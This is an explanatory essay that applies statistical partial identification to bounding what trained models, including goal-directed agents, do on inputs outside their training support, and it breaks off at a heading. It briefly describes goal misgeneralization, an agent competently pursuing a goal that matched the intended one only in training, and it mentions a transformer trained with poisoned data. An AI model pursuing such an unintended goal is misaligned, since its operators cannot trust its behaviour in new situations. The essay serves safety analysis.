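# Bounding what a trained model will do outside its training support

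## What it means to act outside the training support

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or text, and returns an output, such as a label, a continuation or an action. Training selects this function from a very large family by adjusting numerical settings until the outputs score well on a collection of examples. Usually many functions in the family would score equally well on these examples, and on any number of others of the same kind, but return different outputs for inputs unlike any of the examples.

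Partial identification is the branch of statistics that studies what can be concluded in such a case. An analyst who uses it reports every answer compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, instead of the single estimate a conventional analysis would give. From the 1990s on, econometricians turned scattered earlier results into a coherent field, mostly while working on missing survey answers and untried policies, as Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. The same reasoning applies to a model given inputs that its training didn't cover.

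### Two features that always agree

Suppose a warehouse trains a model to pick out the crates that belong in its cold room. The model receives only each crate's lid color (blue or white) and label shape (round or square). While the warehouse collects examples, its only supplier packs chilled food in blue-lidded crates with round labels and everything else in white-lidded crates with square labels, so the examples contain only those two combinations.

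The training *distribution* gives the probability of each kind of crate. Suppose half the crates have blue lids and round labels, half have white lids and square labels, and the two mixed kinds have probability zero. An input is on the distribution's *support* if there is positive probability of an observation arbitrarily close to it, and off the support if some neighbourhood around it has probability zero (Manski 1992, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*). Closeness matters for inputs like photographs, which hardly ever occur twice. It makes no difference for the crates, where a blue lid with a square label is off the support because that combination has probability zero.

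A rule for the cold room assigns yes or no to each of four kinds of crate, so there are sixteen possible rules. The training data fix two of the four answers, so four of the rules fit the data.

| Rule | Blue, round | White, square | Blue, square | White, round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lid | cold | not cold | cold | not cold |
| Follow the label | cold | not cold | not cold | cold |
| Require both signs | cold | not cold | not cold | not cold |
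| Accept either sign | cold | not cold | cold | cold |

The *fitting functions* are all the functions that a training process could return with equally good performance on the training distribution. Older work on learning calls this set the version space. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes a related set, the Rashomon set, as the models whose error on the data is within some tolerance of the best model's error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many fitting functions, and its retraining experiments found large differences between them.

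Image classifiers face the crate problem whenever objects and backgrounds go together, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation images while relying on different visual clues. Language models face it too. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024), Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every such string follows two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt like "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in training, but a model could still complete it so that the counts match. The ordinarily trained model did this for 43.7 percent of such prompts. The researchers then trained two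 more models with an extra term in the objective, one using helpful data and one using poisoned data. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the counts.

### New proportions and new inputs

*Distribution shift* means any difference between the inputs in training and those in deployment. Some shifts stay inside the support. If the supplier starts sending 80 percent blue crates with round labels and 20 percent white ones with square labels, all four rules still agree on every crate. A model's average error may change, because the model may be worse at one kind of crate than the other, but the new average can be calculated from the old data by weighting each training example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, here 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the blue crates and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the white ones.

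This technique, importance weighting, fails for inputs outside the training support. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reweighted average equals the true deployment error whenever the training support covers the deployment support. When deployment also includes inputs outside the training support, there are no training examples of them to weight, so the reweighted average omits the model's loss on those inputs and is too low for every classifier. Fang and colleagues define the support over pairs of input and correct label, so a familiar crate whose correct label has changed can also fall outside it. Defining the support over inputs alone separates changes in the inputs from changes in their correct labels.

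Real distribution shifts combine several kinds of change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) discusses a model that predicts employment from census data. The model was trained in West Virginia, where it is 70 percent accurate, but it is only 61 percent accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people from groups for which the model was already less accurate, people with the same demographics may have different chances of holding a job there, or the state may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. The paper measures the change in job chances only on kinds of people found in both states, because the average error at a given input is undefined in a state where that input never occurs.

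Often nobody knows where the training support ends. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual tests for distribution shift do not show whether the support has also changed. The boundary is even harder to find for language models trained on enormous collections of text. *At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 paper on the limits of transformer generalization, avoids this problem by using a toy model trained from scratch, character by character, on machine-written children's stories. These stories should contain no typing errors, so a misspelt word is almost certainly new to the model.

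The boundary of the support also matters less than the definition suggests, because thin coverage poses much the same problem as no coverage. Suppose one training crate in a million had a blue lid and a square label, and a model loses one point per mistake. A model that misjudges every such crate loses a millionth of a point on average, which no realistic test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues call this ε-non-identifiability. They prove a case of it for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their simplified setting, however small a gap in fit one allows, some model within that gap lacks this ability once prompts are long enough. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) treats thin and missing coverage alike, giving estimates inside a well-covered region and bounds for the rest.

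### Error that more data shrinks, and error that it leaves alone

Statistical error comes from having a finite sample. Suppose half the crates sampled at the warehouse belong in the cold room. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all its crates that belong there extends about ten percentage points either side of one half with a sample of a hundred crates, and about one point either side with ten thousand.

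The model's behavior on a crate with a blue lid and a square label is a different sort of question, because even ten million more crates from the same supplier would include none like it. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed separating the two difficulties by imagining that we know the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if the sample were infinite. Any question that still remains open is an *identification problem*. Manski adds that more data cannot resolve such a problem, though better data may.

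Suppose the input is a crate's weight, and an analyst wants the average outcome at 20 kilos. She can average over the crates within some distance of 20 kilos and reduce that distance as she collects more crates. If 20 kilos is in the support, her estimate converges to the right answer, provided that the average outcome varies continuously with weight and she does not reduce the distance too fast. But if no crate within five kilos of 20 ever arrives, she will have no crates to average once the distance is below five kilos, however large her sample. Manski's explanation is that changing the outcomes at a point outside the support does not change the probability distribution of what anyone observes.

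The crates are an instance of a more general problem that Manski also describes. When one feature is a function of another in the population, nobody can observe the effect of varying the first while holding the second fixed, because at least one side of the comparison lies outside the support. One can still argue about which rule is more plausible, or gather new data at a point where the candidate rules disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes the second remedy precise by looking for the easiest intervention on which two equally well-fitting models give different answers. In the warehouse, it would be easy to put a square label on a blue crate and observe what happens.

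Until someone does that, we can only narrow the answer to a set. The *identification region* is the set of answers compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, and it does not shrink to a point however large the sample. Suppose a second supplier arrives and the mix becomes 40 percent blue and round, 40 percent white and square, 15 percent blue and square, and 5 percent white and round. The share of crates that the model sends to the cold room is then 40 percent if it requires both signs, 45 if it follows the label, 55 if it follows the lid, and 60 if it accepts either. Those four numbers are the region. "Between 40 and 60 percent" is a *sharp bound*, which nobody can tighten without new data or a new assumption, because each end is attained by some function that fits the data. "Between 30 and 70 percent" is also correct, but looser than necessary. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics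 with Partial Identification*, calls such a looser set an outer region and notes that it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough.

Sharp bounds require ruling out every candidate that the data contradict. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) explains that, for decision policies, a candidate distribution must match the observed one wherever outcomes were available. Otherwise, the bounds may reflect a distribution that could not have produced the data.

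### Three unknowns

The claim that a model is unpredictable outside its training support can mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be almost useless for judging another.

They may mean that nobody knows *which function a training process will return*. The warehouse has not trained its model yet, or plans to retrain it, and training could return any of the four rules. The result may depend on the seed, which fixes the random choices of a training run, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to return some fitting functions rather than others. Apicella and colleagues separate this uncertainty from uncertainty about the data met in deployment, since it arises even when nothing about the task changes. Manski's bounds address it when read as statements about all fitting functions. Bounds on an agent's choices also address it, whether or not the agent's goal is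 known. In goal misgeneralization, a form of the same problem, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Retraining experiments and agents trained on ambiguous goals show which functions training returns in practice.

Or they may mean that nobody knows *what a finished model does on inputs that nobody has tried*. This question has a definite answer for any given input, which one can find by running the model. Reizinger and colleagues observe that the training distribution has no defined continuation for a prompt of probability zero, but the trained model still has one. In the warehouse, two test crates would settle the matter without any theory of fitting functions. But a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 prompts of a hundred fragments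 each. Tests, formal proofs and rules for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs address this unknown, and experiments that put language models in new situations sample a small part of it.

The remaining worry is whether the outputs are right or harmful in a changed world. Suppose the supplier starts shipping paint in blue crates with round labels. The input is on the support, the model is fully known, and its output is the same as before, but that output is now wrong. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives a linguistic example, in which a word that used to signal a negative opinion becomes slang for something good. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal the error, because the change happened outside the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that no amount of data from the old domain removes error caused by a change of domain,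 and that resolving it usually takes new data, recalibration or knowledge of the domain. Assumptions about stable mechanisms address this unknown. Structural causal models express these mechanisms as equations for how each variable arises from others and from unobserved causes. Manski's bounds also address it in their original reading, where the uncertain quantity is an outcome in the world and there is no trained model.

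### What counts as a sound claim

A claim about a model is *sound* if it is true for every function compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. This is stricter than being true. Suppose the warehouse's model follows the lid, and the manager predicts that it will send blue crates with square labels to the cold room. She is right, but the training data alone did not justify certainty, since a model that followed the label would have behaved the same way on that data. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) make this distinction for images of partly hidden scenes in *Inference Equivalence and Quotient Coding*. A claim may be true of the actual scene and still lack support, because it would be false of another scene compatible with the same measurements.

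This standard still allows useful claims. The manager can soundly claim that between 40 and 60 percent of the second supplier's mix will go to the cold room. If she assumes that the model responds to exactly one feature, she can also claim that it will accept exactly one of the two new kinds of crate, and that the share will be either 45 or 55 percent, though she still does not know which rule it follows. These new claims depend on the assumption and may be false if it is. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The trade-off is more severe outside the support, because an assumption can fail there without conflicting with the training data.

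Meng and colleagues also show that mistakes about the compatible set differ in their effects. Leaving out a compatible possibility can produce an unsupported claim, while including an impossible one can only keep the analyst from making a claim she was entitled to make. The same asymmetry applies to searches through finite collections. One retrained model that leaves a blue, square-labelled crate in the warm refutes the claim that all fitting functions send it to the cold room, but fifty that all send it there do not establish the claim unless there is further reason to think they cover the possibilities.

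This approach gives a rule that training would return once in a billion runs the same weight as the rule it nearly always returns. Most engineers would ignore the first rule, and they may be right to, but they are then relying on a belief about inductive bias. That belief belongs among the named assumptions, along with any belief about smoothness or mechanism. To keep such beliefs visible, Molinari describes first finding what the data alone allow, then adding assumptions in steps and reporting how each one changes the region.

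## What the training data alone allow

Molinari starts by finding what the data alone allow. For the rate at which a model's outputs will be harmful, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The no-assumption bound

Divide the inputs that a model will meet in deployment into those on its training support and those off it. Let *q* be the share off the support, *m* the rate of harmful outputs on the rest, and *u* the rate of harmful outputs on the off-support inputs. By the law of total probability, the rate in a whole population is the average of the rates in its parts, weighted by their sizes:

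overall harm rate = (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × *u*

The developer can estimate *m* by testing the model on familiar inputs. Suppose for now that she also knows *q*. Her on-support data tell her nothing about *u*, but a rate cannot be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives the no-assumption bound:

(1 − *q*) × *m* ≤ overall harm rate ≤ (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q*

The interval for the overall harm rate is as wide as *q*, the share of deployment inputs that are off-support. If *q* is 2 percent and the harm rate on the remaining inputs is 0.1 percent, the overall rate lies between 0.098 and 2.098 percent, or between 980 and 20,980 harmful outputs per million inputs.

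More data of the same kind barely narrows the interval. With 10,000 test examples, the developer's estimate of *m* has a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. A million more examples reduce the margin to about 0.006 points, so she knows both ends of the interval more precisely, but they are still 2 points apart. Even if she trains the model until it never causes harm on the support, the interval is still 2 points wide, running from 0 to 2 percent.

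Manski first published the bound in 1989, for surveys in which some people can't be found again. In his example, which Molinari retells, a researcher wants to know how many homeless people have a home six months later but can find only some of the people first interviewed. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) applies the same reasoning to experiments. An experiment on a known fraction of a population bounds the result for the whole population, even if none of its findings carry over to the people left out, but the interval can be very wide. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) report that 67.1 percent of households responded to the main US labor survey in July 2025, so the bound on any yes-or-no question about all households is about 33 points wide. Recent US election polls often have response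 rates below 2 percent, which leaves an interval of more than 98 points.

The proof that the bound is sharp starts with any function that fits the training data and builds two others from it. Both copy its output on every input in the support. Off the support, one always returns a harmless output, such as a refusal, and the other always returns a harmful one. Training examples and held-out examples from the same distribution fall on the support, so the three functions get identical scores on any number of them. In deployment, the harmless version reaches the lower end of the bound and the harmful version reaches the upper end. Molinari's proof works the same way, assigning first the lowest possible outcome and then the highest to everyone the survey missed.

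The construction requires that every input outside the training support have both a harmful and a harmless possible output, and that the function family contain both the harmful and the harmless function. Large neural networks can approximate both functions very closely. Whether training would ever produce the harmful one depends on inductive bias, which the bound does not address.

The upper end also depends on harm having a maximum. If the developer measures damage in dollars, with no ceiling, the off-support inputs could raise the average without limit. Molinari gives bounds on percentiles, which don't require a maximum. With *q* at 2 percent, the median damage over all inputs must lie between about the 49th and 51st percentiles of the damage on the support. But the 99th percentile, which matters more to someone worried about rare disasters, has no upper bound, because the worst 1 percent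 of cases could all come from the 2 percent that nobody has examined.

### New proportions of familiar inputs

The data allow a much stronger conclusion when deployment changes only the proportions of inputs already on the support. Let *W* be the largest ratio between an input's probability (or density) in deployment and in training, and let *m* now be the harm rate on the training distribution. No input contributes more than *W* times as much harm in deployment as in training, so the deployment harm rate is at most *W* × *m*. When the warehouse's supplier moved from an even split to 80 percent blue crates and 20 percent white ones, the ratios were 1.6 for blue and 0.4 for white. A model that misjudged 0.1 percent of the training crates would misjudge between 0.04 and 0.16 percent of the new mix. It would reach the upper figure if all its mistakes were on blue crates.

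Here, better training that cuts *m* tenfold also cuts the bound tenfold. If a share *q* of deployment inputs is off-support, the overall rate is at most *W* × *m* + *q*. With *W* at 5 and the earlier figures, this limit is 2.5 percent.

Thin coverage makes *W* large. If a type of crate made up one in a million training examples but makes up one in a hundred deployment examples, *W* is 10,000. A model that misjudges only those crates then has a deployment error of 1 percent, the most the bound permits.

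In practice the density ratio is hard to learn. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, tested several methods on a model that predicts a range for a wine's quality score. They calibrated the ranges on white wines and wanted them to contain the true score for 90 percent of red wines. Uncorrected ranges fell short of 90 percent, and so did ranges corrected with an estimated density ratio, because the estimate was imperfect. Ranges designed to hold for every distribution within a set distance of the white wines exceeded 90 percent but were extremely wide. Their own method reached 90 percent with much narrower ranges by adding an assumption about the shape of the true ratio. All of this assumes that a wine with given measurements has the same chance of each score whether it is red or white.

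A cap on the ratio is also a stronger assumption than it looks. If crate weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one kilo, centered on 20 kilos in training and 21 in deployment, the ratio is about 90 at 25 kilos and keeps growing, so no finite *W* exists. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the ratio between two bell curves has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero, the curves must be identical. The paper compares treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to training and deployment. If the ratio always lies between 1/9 and 9, no classifier can sort an even mixture of the two groups with more than 90 percent accuracy. Each extra feature can give a classifier more information, so for independent features and a fixed cap, the average difference between the groups'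 means must shrink toward zero as features are added. This suggests a rough check: if a classifier can sort an even mixture of training and deployment inputs with 99 percent accuracy, the ratio must reach 99 or fall to 1/99 somewhere.

### Why continuity does not help

Manski showed in 1992 that assuming continuity is not enough to rule out harmful behavior outside the support. He was addressing the objection that the harmful function in the sharpness proof is absurd because it changes its behavior abruptly at the edge of the support, when inputs just outside should be treated like those just inside.

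The analyst again wants an average at 20 kilos, here the breakage rate, but has data only on crates weighing between 5 and 15 kilos. If the rate varies continuously with weight, then it is close to the 15-kilo rate for weights close enough to 15. But continuity does not determine whether 20 is close enough, or limit how different the two rates may be. For any possible rate at 20 kilos, some continuous curve fits all the data and passes through that rate. A numerical limit on how fast the rate can change with weight would give a bound, but that is a further assumption.

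The analyst needs what Manski calls a *global restriction*, an assumption that ties the value at one point to values far away. The usual example is a straight line. If breakage is linear in weight, the data between 5 and 15 kilos determine the line, which then gives a value at 20 kilos or at 2,000. *Into the danger zone* (2026) uses a much richer family, the holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. The paper proves that estimates of such functions can converge to the truth well beyond the region that supplied the training data, at rates that depend on how regular the function is and how far out the test inputs lie. The guarantee requires the function to be holomorphic, and outside mathematics and physics it is often hard to say why a quantity should have this property.

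A trained network extends its pattern beyond the training data whether or not anyone has justified doing so. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small networks trained to reproduce *x*² between −3 and 3, which approximate the curve with straight segments. With more data, the networks placed the segments better and their error fell almost tenfold, but they still continued the last segment in a straight line beyond the data, and nothing in their output marked where the data ended. A line that leaves the curve at *x* = 3 with the curve's slope reaches 51 at *x* = 10, where the correct value is 100.

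The analyst can test her global restriction on the support. If breakage between 5 and 15 kilos is visibly curved, a standard test will reject the straight line. But if the restriction fails only off the support, Manski calls the failure "inherently not detectable". A statistical test uses only the data, and two theories that differ only off the support give every possible dataset the same probability, so any test rejects the false theory exactly as often as it would reject the true one. The same limit appears in machine learning, where *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) starts from the fact that accuracy in a new domain cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions.

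### The price of a narrower answer

The Law of Decreasing Credibility comes from Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). Setting *q* to 2 percent and *m* to 0.1 percent illustrates the trade-off between strength and credibility.

| Assumption about off-support inputs | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.098% to 2.098% |
| At most half the outputs are harmful | 0.098% to 1.098% |
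| At most a tenth are harmful | 0.098% to 0.298% |
| The harm rate is the same as on the support | 0.1% |

A lower row logically implies the rows above it, so it can't be more probable than they are. The law ranks two assumptions only when one implies the other, and it doesn't measure how credible either one is. Manski admits that credibility is hard to define, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

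The on-support data cannot contradict the assumption in any row of the table, because each assumption concerns only outputs that nobody has observed. Manski calls such assumptions non-refutable. But the developer's data can refute an assumption about the overall rate, such as that it is below 0.05 percent, because the familiar inputs alone contribute 0.098 percent.

The bottom row is the machine-learning version of a common assumption in survey research, that data are *missing at random*, meaning that people who don't answer resemble people who do. Anyone who quotes a model's test-set harm rate as its deployment harm rate makes this assumption, usually without saying so. Dominitz and Manski accept it for ideal randomized experiments, where chance decides which outcomes go unobserved. Elsewhere they call it *conventional certitude*, a belief researchers accept because other researchers do.

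In a 2026 paper on underdetermined theories, which are theories the evidence cannot separate, Manski defends reporting the whole interval against several opposing views. One view is that science should settle on a single theory, by preferring the simplest (Occam's razor) or by using a statistical test. For example, medical researchers often keep the standard treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. They conventionally allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis and a 10 to 20 percent chance of wrongly keeping it, however much harm each mistake would do. Manski objects that people can act without first accepting one theory.

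He also objects to replacing the question with an easier one. When economists cannot estimate a policy's effect on the population they care about, they sometimes estimate it for a subgroup where the data do reveal it. He compares this to a drunk looking for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. Reporting a model's harm rate on familiar inputs can similarly replace the harder question of how it behaves on unfamiliar ones.

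The most practical complaint is that the intervals are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Others call assumption-free analysis nihilistic. Dominitz and Manski agree when an analyst ignores credible information, but not when she has little understanding of why the data are missing.

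A wide interval can still guide a decision. Suppose human staff could do the model's job with a known harm rate of 1.2 percent. A manager who wants the best worst case chooses the staff, because the model's rate could be as high as 2.098 percent. A manager who uses *minimax regret*, the criterion Manski favors, picks the option that could fall short of the better one by the least. She chooses the model, because its harm rate could exceed the staff's by at most 0.898 percentage points, while the staff's could exceed the model's by up to 1.102. If she can divide the work, she minimizes her maximum regret by giving about 45 percent to the staff and 55 percent to the model, which limits it to about half a percentage point. Manski concedes that none of these choices is provably optimal.

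### Which inputs count as new

So far we have assumed that the developer knows *q*. She usually doesn't, and if *q* could be anything, so could the overall harm rate. Researchers can calculate a limit on *q* in artificial tasks where they set both the training and test distributions. *Positional Attention* (2024) does this for models that compute with lists of numbers and are then tested on numbers from a wider range. With two numbers per list and the range scaled up by a factor of two, at most 44 percent of test lists fall inside the training domain. With eight numbers and a factor of ten, at most 0.34 percent do, and the no-assumption bound is almost as wide as possible.

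For a real deployment, the developer could collect unlabeled inputs and check how many are unlike the training data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, give a reason to expect this to require many inputs. They prove that the number of examples needed to adapt a model to a new domain grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two domains are related. Most of those examples can be unlabeled.

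One popular way to define "unlike the training data" for something like a photograph with 150,000 numbers in it uses the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. An input inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside as extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that almost everything is extrapolation by this standard. For points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall in the hull only once the sample exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, which is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions. Summarizing the images with a trained network did not help much. When each image was represented by 30 of the 512 numbers in the network's summary, only about 1 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull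 of a million training images.

Those test images came from the standard benchmark, where image classifiers do well, so being outside the hull predicts little about performance. The hull also differs from the support. A new draw from the training distribution is on the support with probability one, even if it lies outside the hull of the existing examples. The average of two training photographs is inside the hull, but it is a double exposure that the training distribution might never produce. Still, nearly every long prompt or detailed image is new in some respect, and no finite sample can show whether a region without examples has zero probability or only a very small one. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls incomplete coverage typical of high-dimensional problems.

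Analysts therefore describe inputs by a smaller set of features and check whether each combination of those features occurred in training. For example, 20 percent of the crates from the warehouse's second supplier have color and label combinations that never occurred in training. An analyst who describes crates by lid color alone finds that *q*, the share of new crates, is zero. If she uses color and label, *q* is 20 percent. If the model could also read serial numbers and she included them, every crate would be new and *q* would be 100 percent. Describing crates by color alone gives a single confident answer about what the model will do, but that answer is wrong if the model follows the label. By leaving out the label, she has assumed that it doesn't affect the model's output.

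Whether a material lies outside a model's training support depends on how the model represents it. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models on over 700 tasks that required predicting properties of materials with, for example, a chemical element missing from the training data. For 85 percent of the elements left out of one large database, their best model explained more than 95 percent of the variation in the energy needed to form the compounds. When the researchers examined the models' representations, they found that the test materials in most tasks lay in regions the training data covered well. A model can place a new element among familiar ones if it receives the element's electronegativity and position in the periodic table, but not if it receives only an arbitrary code for each element.

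The exceptions included hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The tasks with the worst predictions consisted mainly of materials outside the covered regions, and on those tasks more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. The researchers could check their features against known answers, but a developer who picks features before deployment doesn't have these answers for the inputs that worry her.

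### Reading a wide interval

The bound is most useful for rejecting claims that the evidence can't support. To guarantee an overall harm rate of at most *t* without assumptions, a developer needs the off-support share of deployment inputs, *q*, to be at most (*t* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the harm rate on familiar inputs. If *t* is 0.5 percent and *m* is 0.1 percent, *q* can be at most about 0.4 percent. If *q* is actually 2 percent, no amount of testing on familiar inputs can justify the guarantee, and the developer must either test the unfamiliar inputs or defend an assumption about them.

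An upper end of 2.1 percent does not show that the model is dangerous, nor does the lower end show that it is safe. Li and colleagues' models mostly did well on elements absent from their training data, even though the bound allowed for them to fail every time. Most people would find it far-fetched that a model is harmful on every unfamiliar input, but ruling that out requires more information, such as what goal the model pursues.

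## Bounds on the choices of an agent whose goal is known

If a model is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, an observer who knows the goal should be able to rule out some of the behavior that the no-assumption bound allows. For example, an agent that maximizes recoveries will not assign treatments at random, even to a new kind of patient. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much behavior can be ruled out, assuming that the agent takes whichever action has the best expected result according to its world model. The observer cannot see this world model, and many different ones would have led to the same behavior in training, so the agent's choice in a new environment may still be uncertain.

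### Beliefs that match the training environment

Bellot and colleagues describe the world with the equations of a structural causal model. One equation might take a patient's treatment, blood pressure and unobserved traits such as fitness, and return whether the patient recovers. An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at a high level replaces the equation for blood pressure. The recovery rate under this drug can differ from the rate among patients who already have high blood pressure, because the traits that raise blood pressure may also affect recovery.

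Another structural causal model represents the agent's *world model*. It summarizes mathematically how the agent chooses, but the agent need not contain anything resembling equations. The agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities that this model implies. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about what would follow each action it could take match the real probabilities there. For example, a medical agent grounded in its training environment has correct beliefs about the recovery rate for each treatment among the training patients. Assuming grounding may be reasonable if the agent learned in that environment by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent according to the rewards its actions receive. But grounding does not require correct beliefs about interventions on other variables, such as blood pressure, so two grounded agents can have world models that differ about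 those interventions.

The *preference gap* between two actions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated from the agent's world model for the new environment. Utility measures success at the goal and runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1. The observer can calculate the lowest value the gap takes in any world model compatible with training, though she cannot calculate the gap itself. If this lowest value is above zero, the agent will not choose the second action. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action in this way, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. When there are only two actions, the two definitions are equivalent.

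The method needs a known goal because behavior alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its world model. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that the same behavior fits many pairings of the two.

### Five types of patient

The paper's main example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, so that as many patients as possible recover. Each patient's blood pressure is either high or low. An unobserved trait divides the patients into five equally common types. The agent will now treat people who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high.

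The table shows two world models the agent might have. Each pair of entries gives the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training? | Recovers on second drug? (model A) | Recovers on second drug? (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | low | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | low | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
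| 4 | high | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | low | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models match the training environment exactly, so an agent with either one is grounded. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4 on the second drug, because those patients already had high blood pressure. But the training data don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond with high blood pressure, and the two models predict different outcomes for them, so an agent with model A will choose treatment 1 and an agent with model B will choose treatment 0.

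Among training patients with high blood pressure, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. If patients on the second drug responded the same way, the preference gap in favor of treatment 1 would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But neither the goal nor grounding requires the recovery rates in the agent's world model to be the same whether a drug or the patient's own traits caused the high blood pressure.

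We can bound the gap between the treatments' recovery rates by applying the no-assumption bound to each treatment. Training determines the outcomes of the 40 percent of patients who already had high blood pressure, but not those of the other 60 percent. Treatment 1 cured all of the 40 percent, so its recovery rate on the second drug is between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 cured half of them, so its rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The gap in favor of treatment 1 can therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favor of treatment 0 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither lower bound is above zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

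Bellot and colleagues write the same calculation in terms of the joint probabilities in the training data, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities under treatments 0 and 1:

lowest gap in favor of treatment 1 = P₁(high, recovers) + P₀(high, does not recover) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

lowest gap in favor of treatment 0 = P₀(high, recovers) + P₁(high, does not recover) − 1 = 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8

Both bounds are sharp. Model B reaches −0.4, and model A would reach −0.8 if type 2 patients on the second drug also recovered with treatment 1.

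### When the observer can rule out an action

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any number of actions and any intervention that sets variables to fixed values. It also allows for other information that the agent receives, called the context. For a given action, let *p* be the probability in training of the condition that the intervention will impose. Let *r* be the probability of that condition and the context together, and let *s* be *r* times the average utility when both occurred. The action's expected utility in the new environment then lies between these limits:

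*s* / (*r* + 1 − *p*) and (*s* + 1 − *p*) / (*r* + 1 − *p*)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if the lower limit for some action is above the upper limit for another. Otherwise, every action is the best choice in some compatible world model, so the observer cannot exclude any of them.

Without any context, *r* equals *p* and both denominators are 1, which gives the formulas for the medical example. Context can weaken the bound. Suppose half the training patients with high blood pressure also had a positive blood test, all of those recovered on treatment 1, and the agent's next patient has a positive test. Then *p* is 0.4, while *r* and *s* are both 0.2, so the lower limit for treatment 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. It falls because the second drug might cause positive tests in patients who will not recover.

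The theorem's usefulness depends heavily on how often the new condition occurred in training. The next table varies how common patients with high blood pressure were in training, while keeping their recovery rates at 100 percent for treatment 1 and 50 percent for treatment 0.

| Training patients with high blood pressure | Lowest gap in favor of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favor of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
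| 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 70% | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| 90% | 0.35 | −0.55 |

The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure. Even if treatment 1 had cured all of these patients and treatment 0 had cured none of them, they would still have to make up more than half of the training patients.

If no training patient had high blood pressure, the limits for each treatment are 0 and 1, and the lowest gap is −1, the same as with no data. So knowing the agent's goal does not help with a condition outside the training support. Theorem 1 is informative when a familiar condition has an unfamiliar cause, such as high blood pressure that comes from a drug.

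### More environments and vaguer changes

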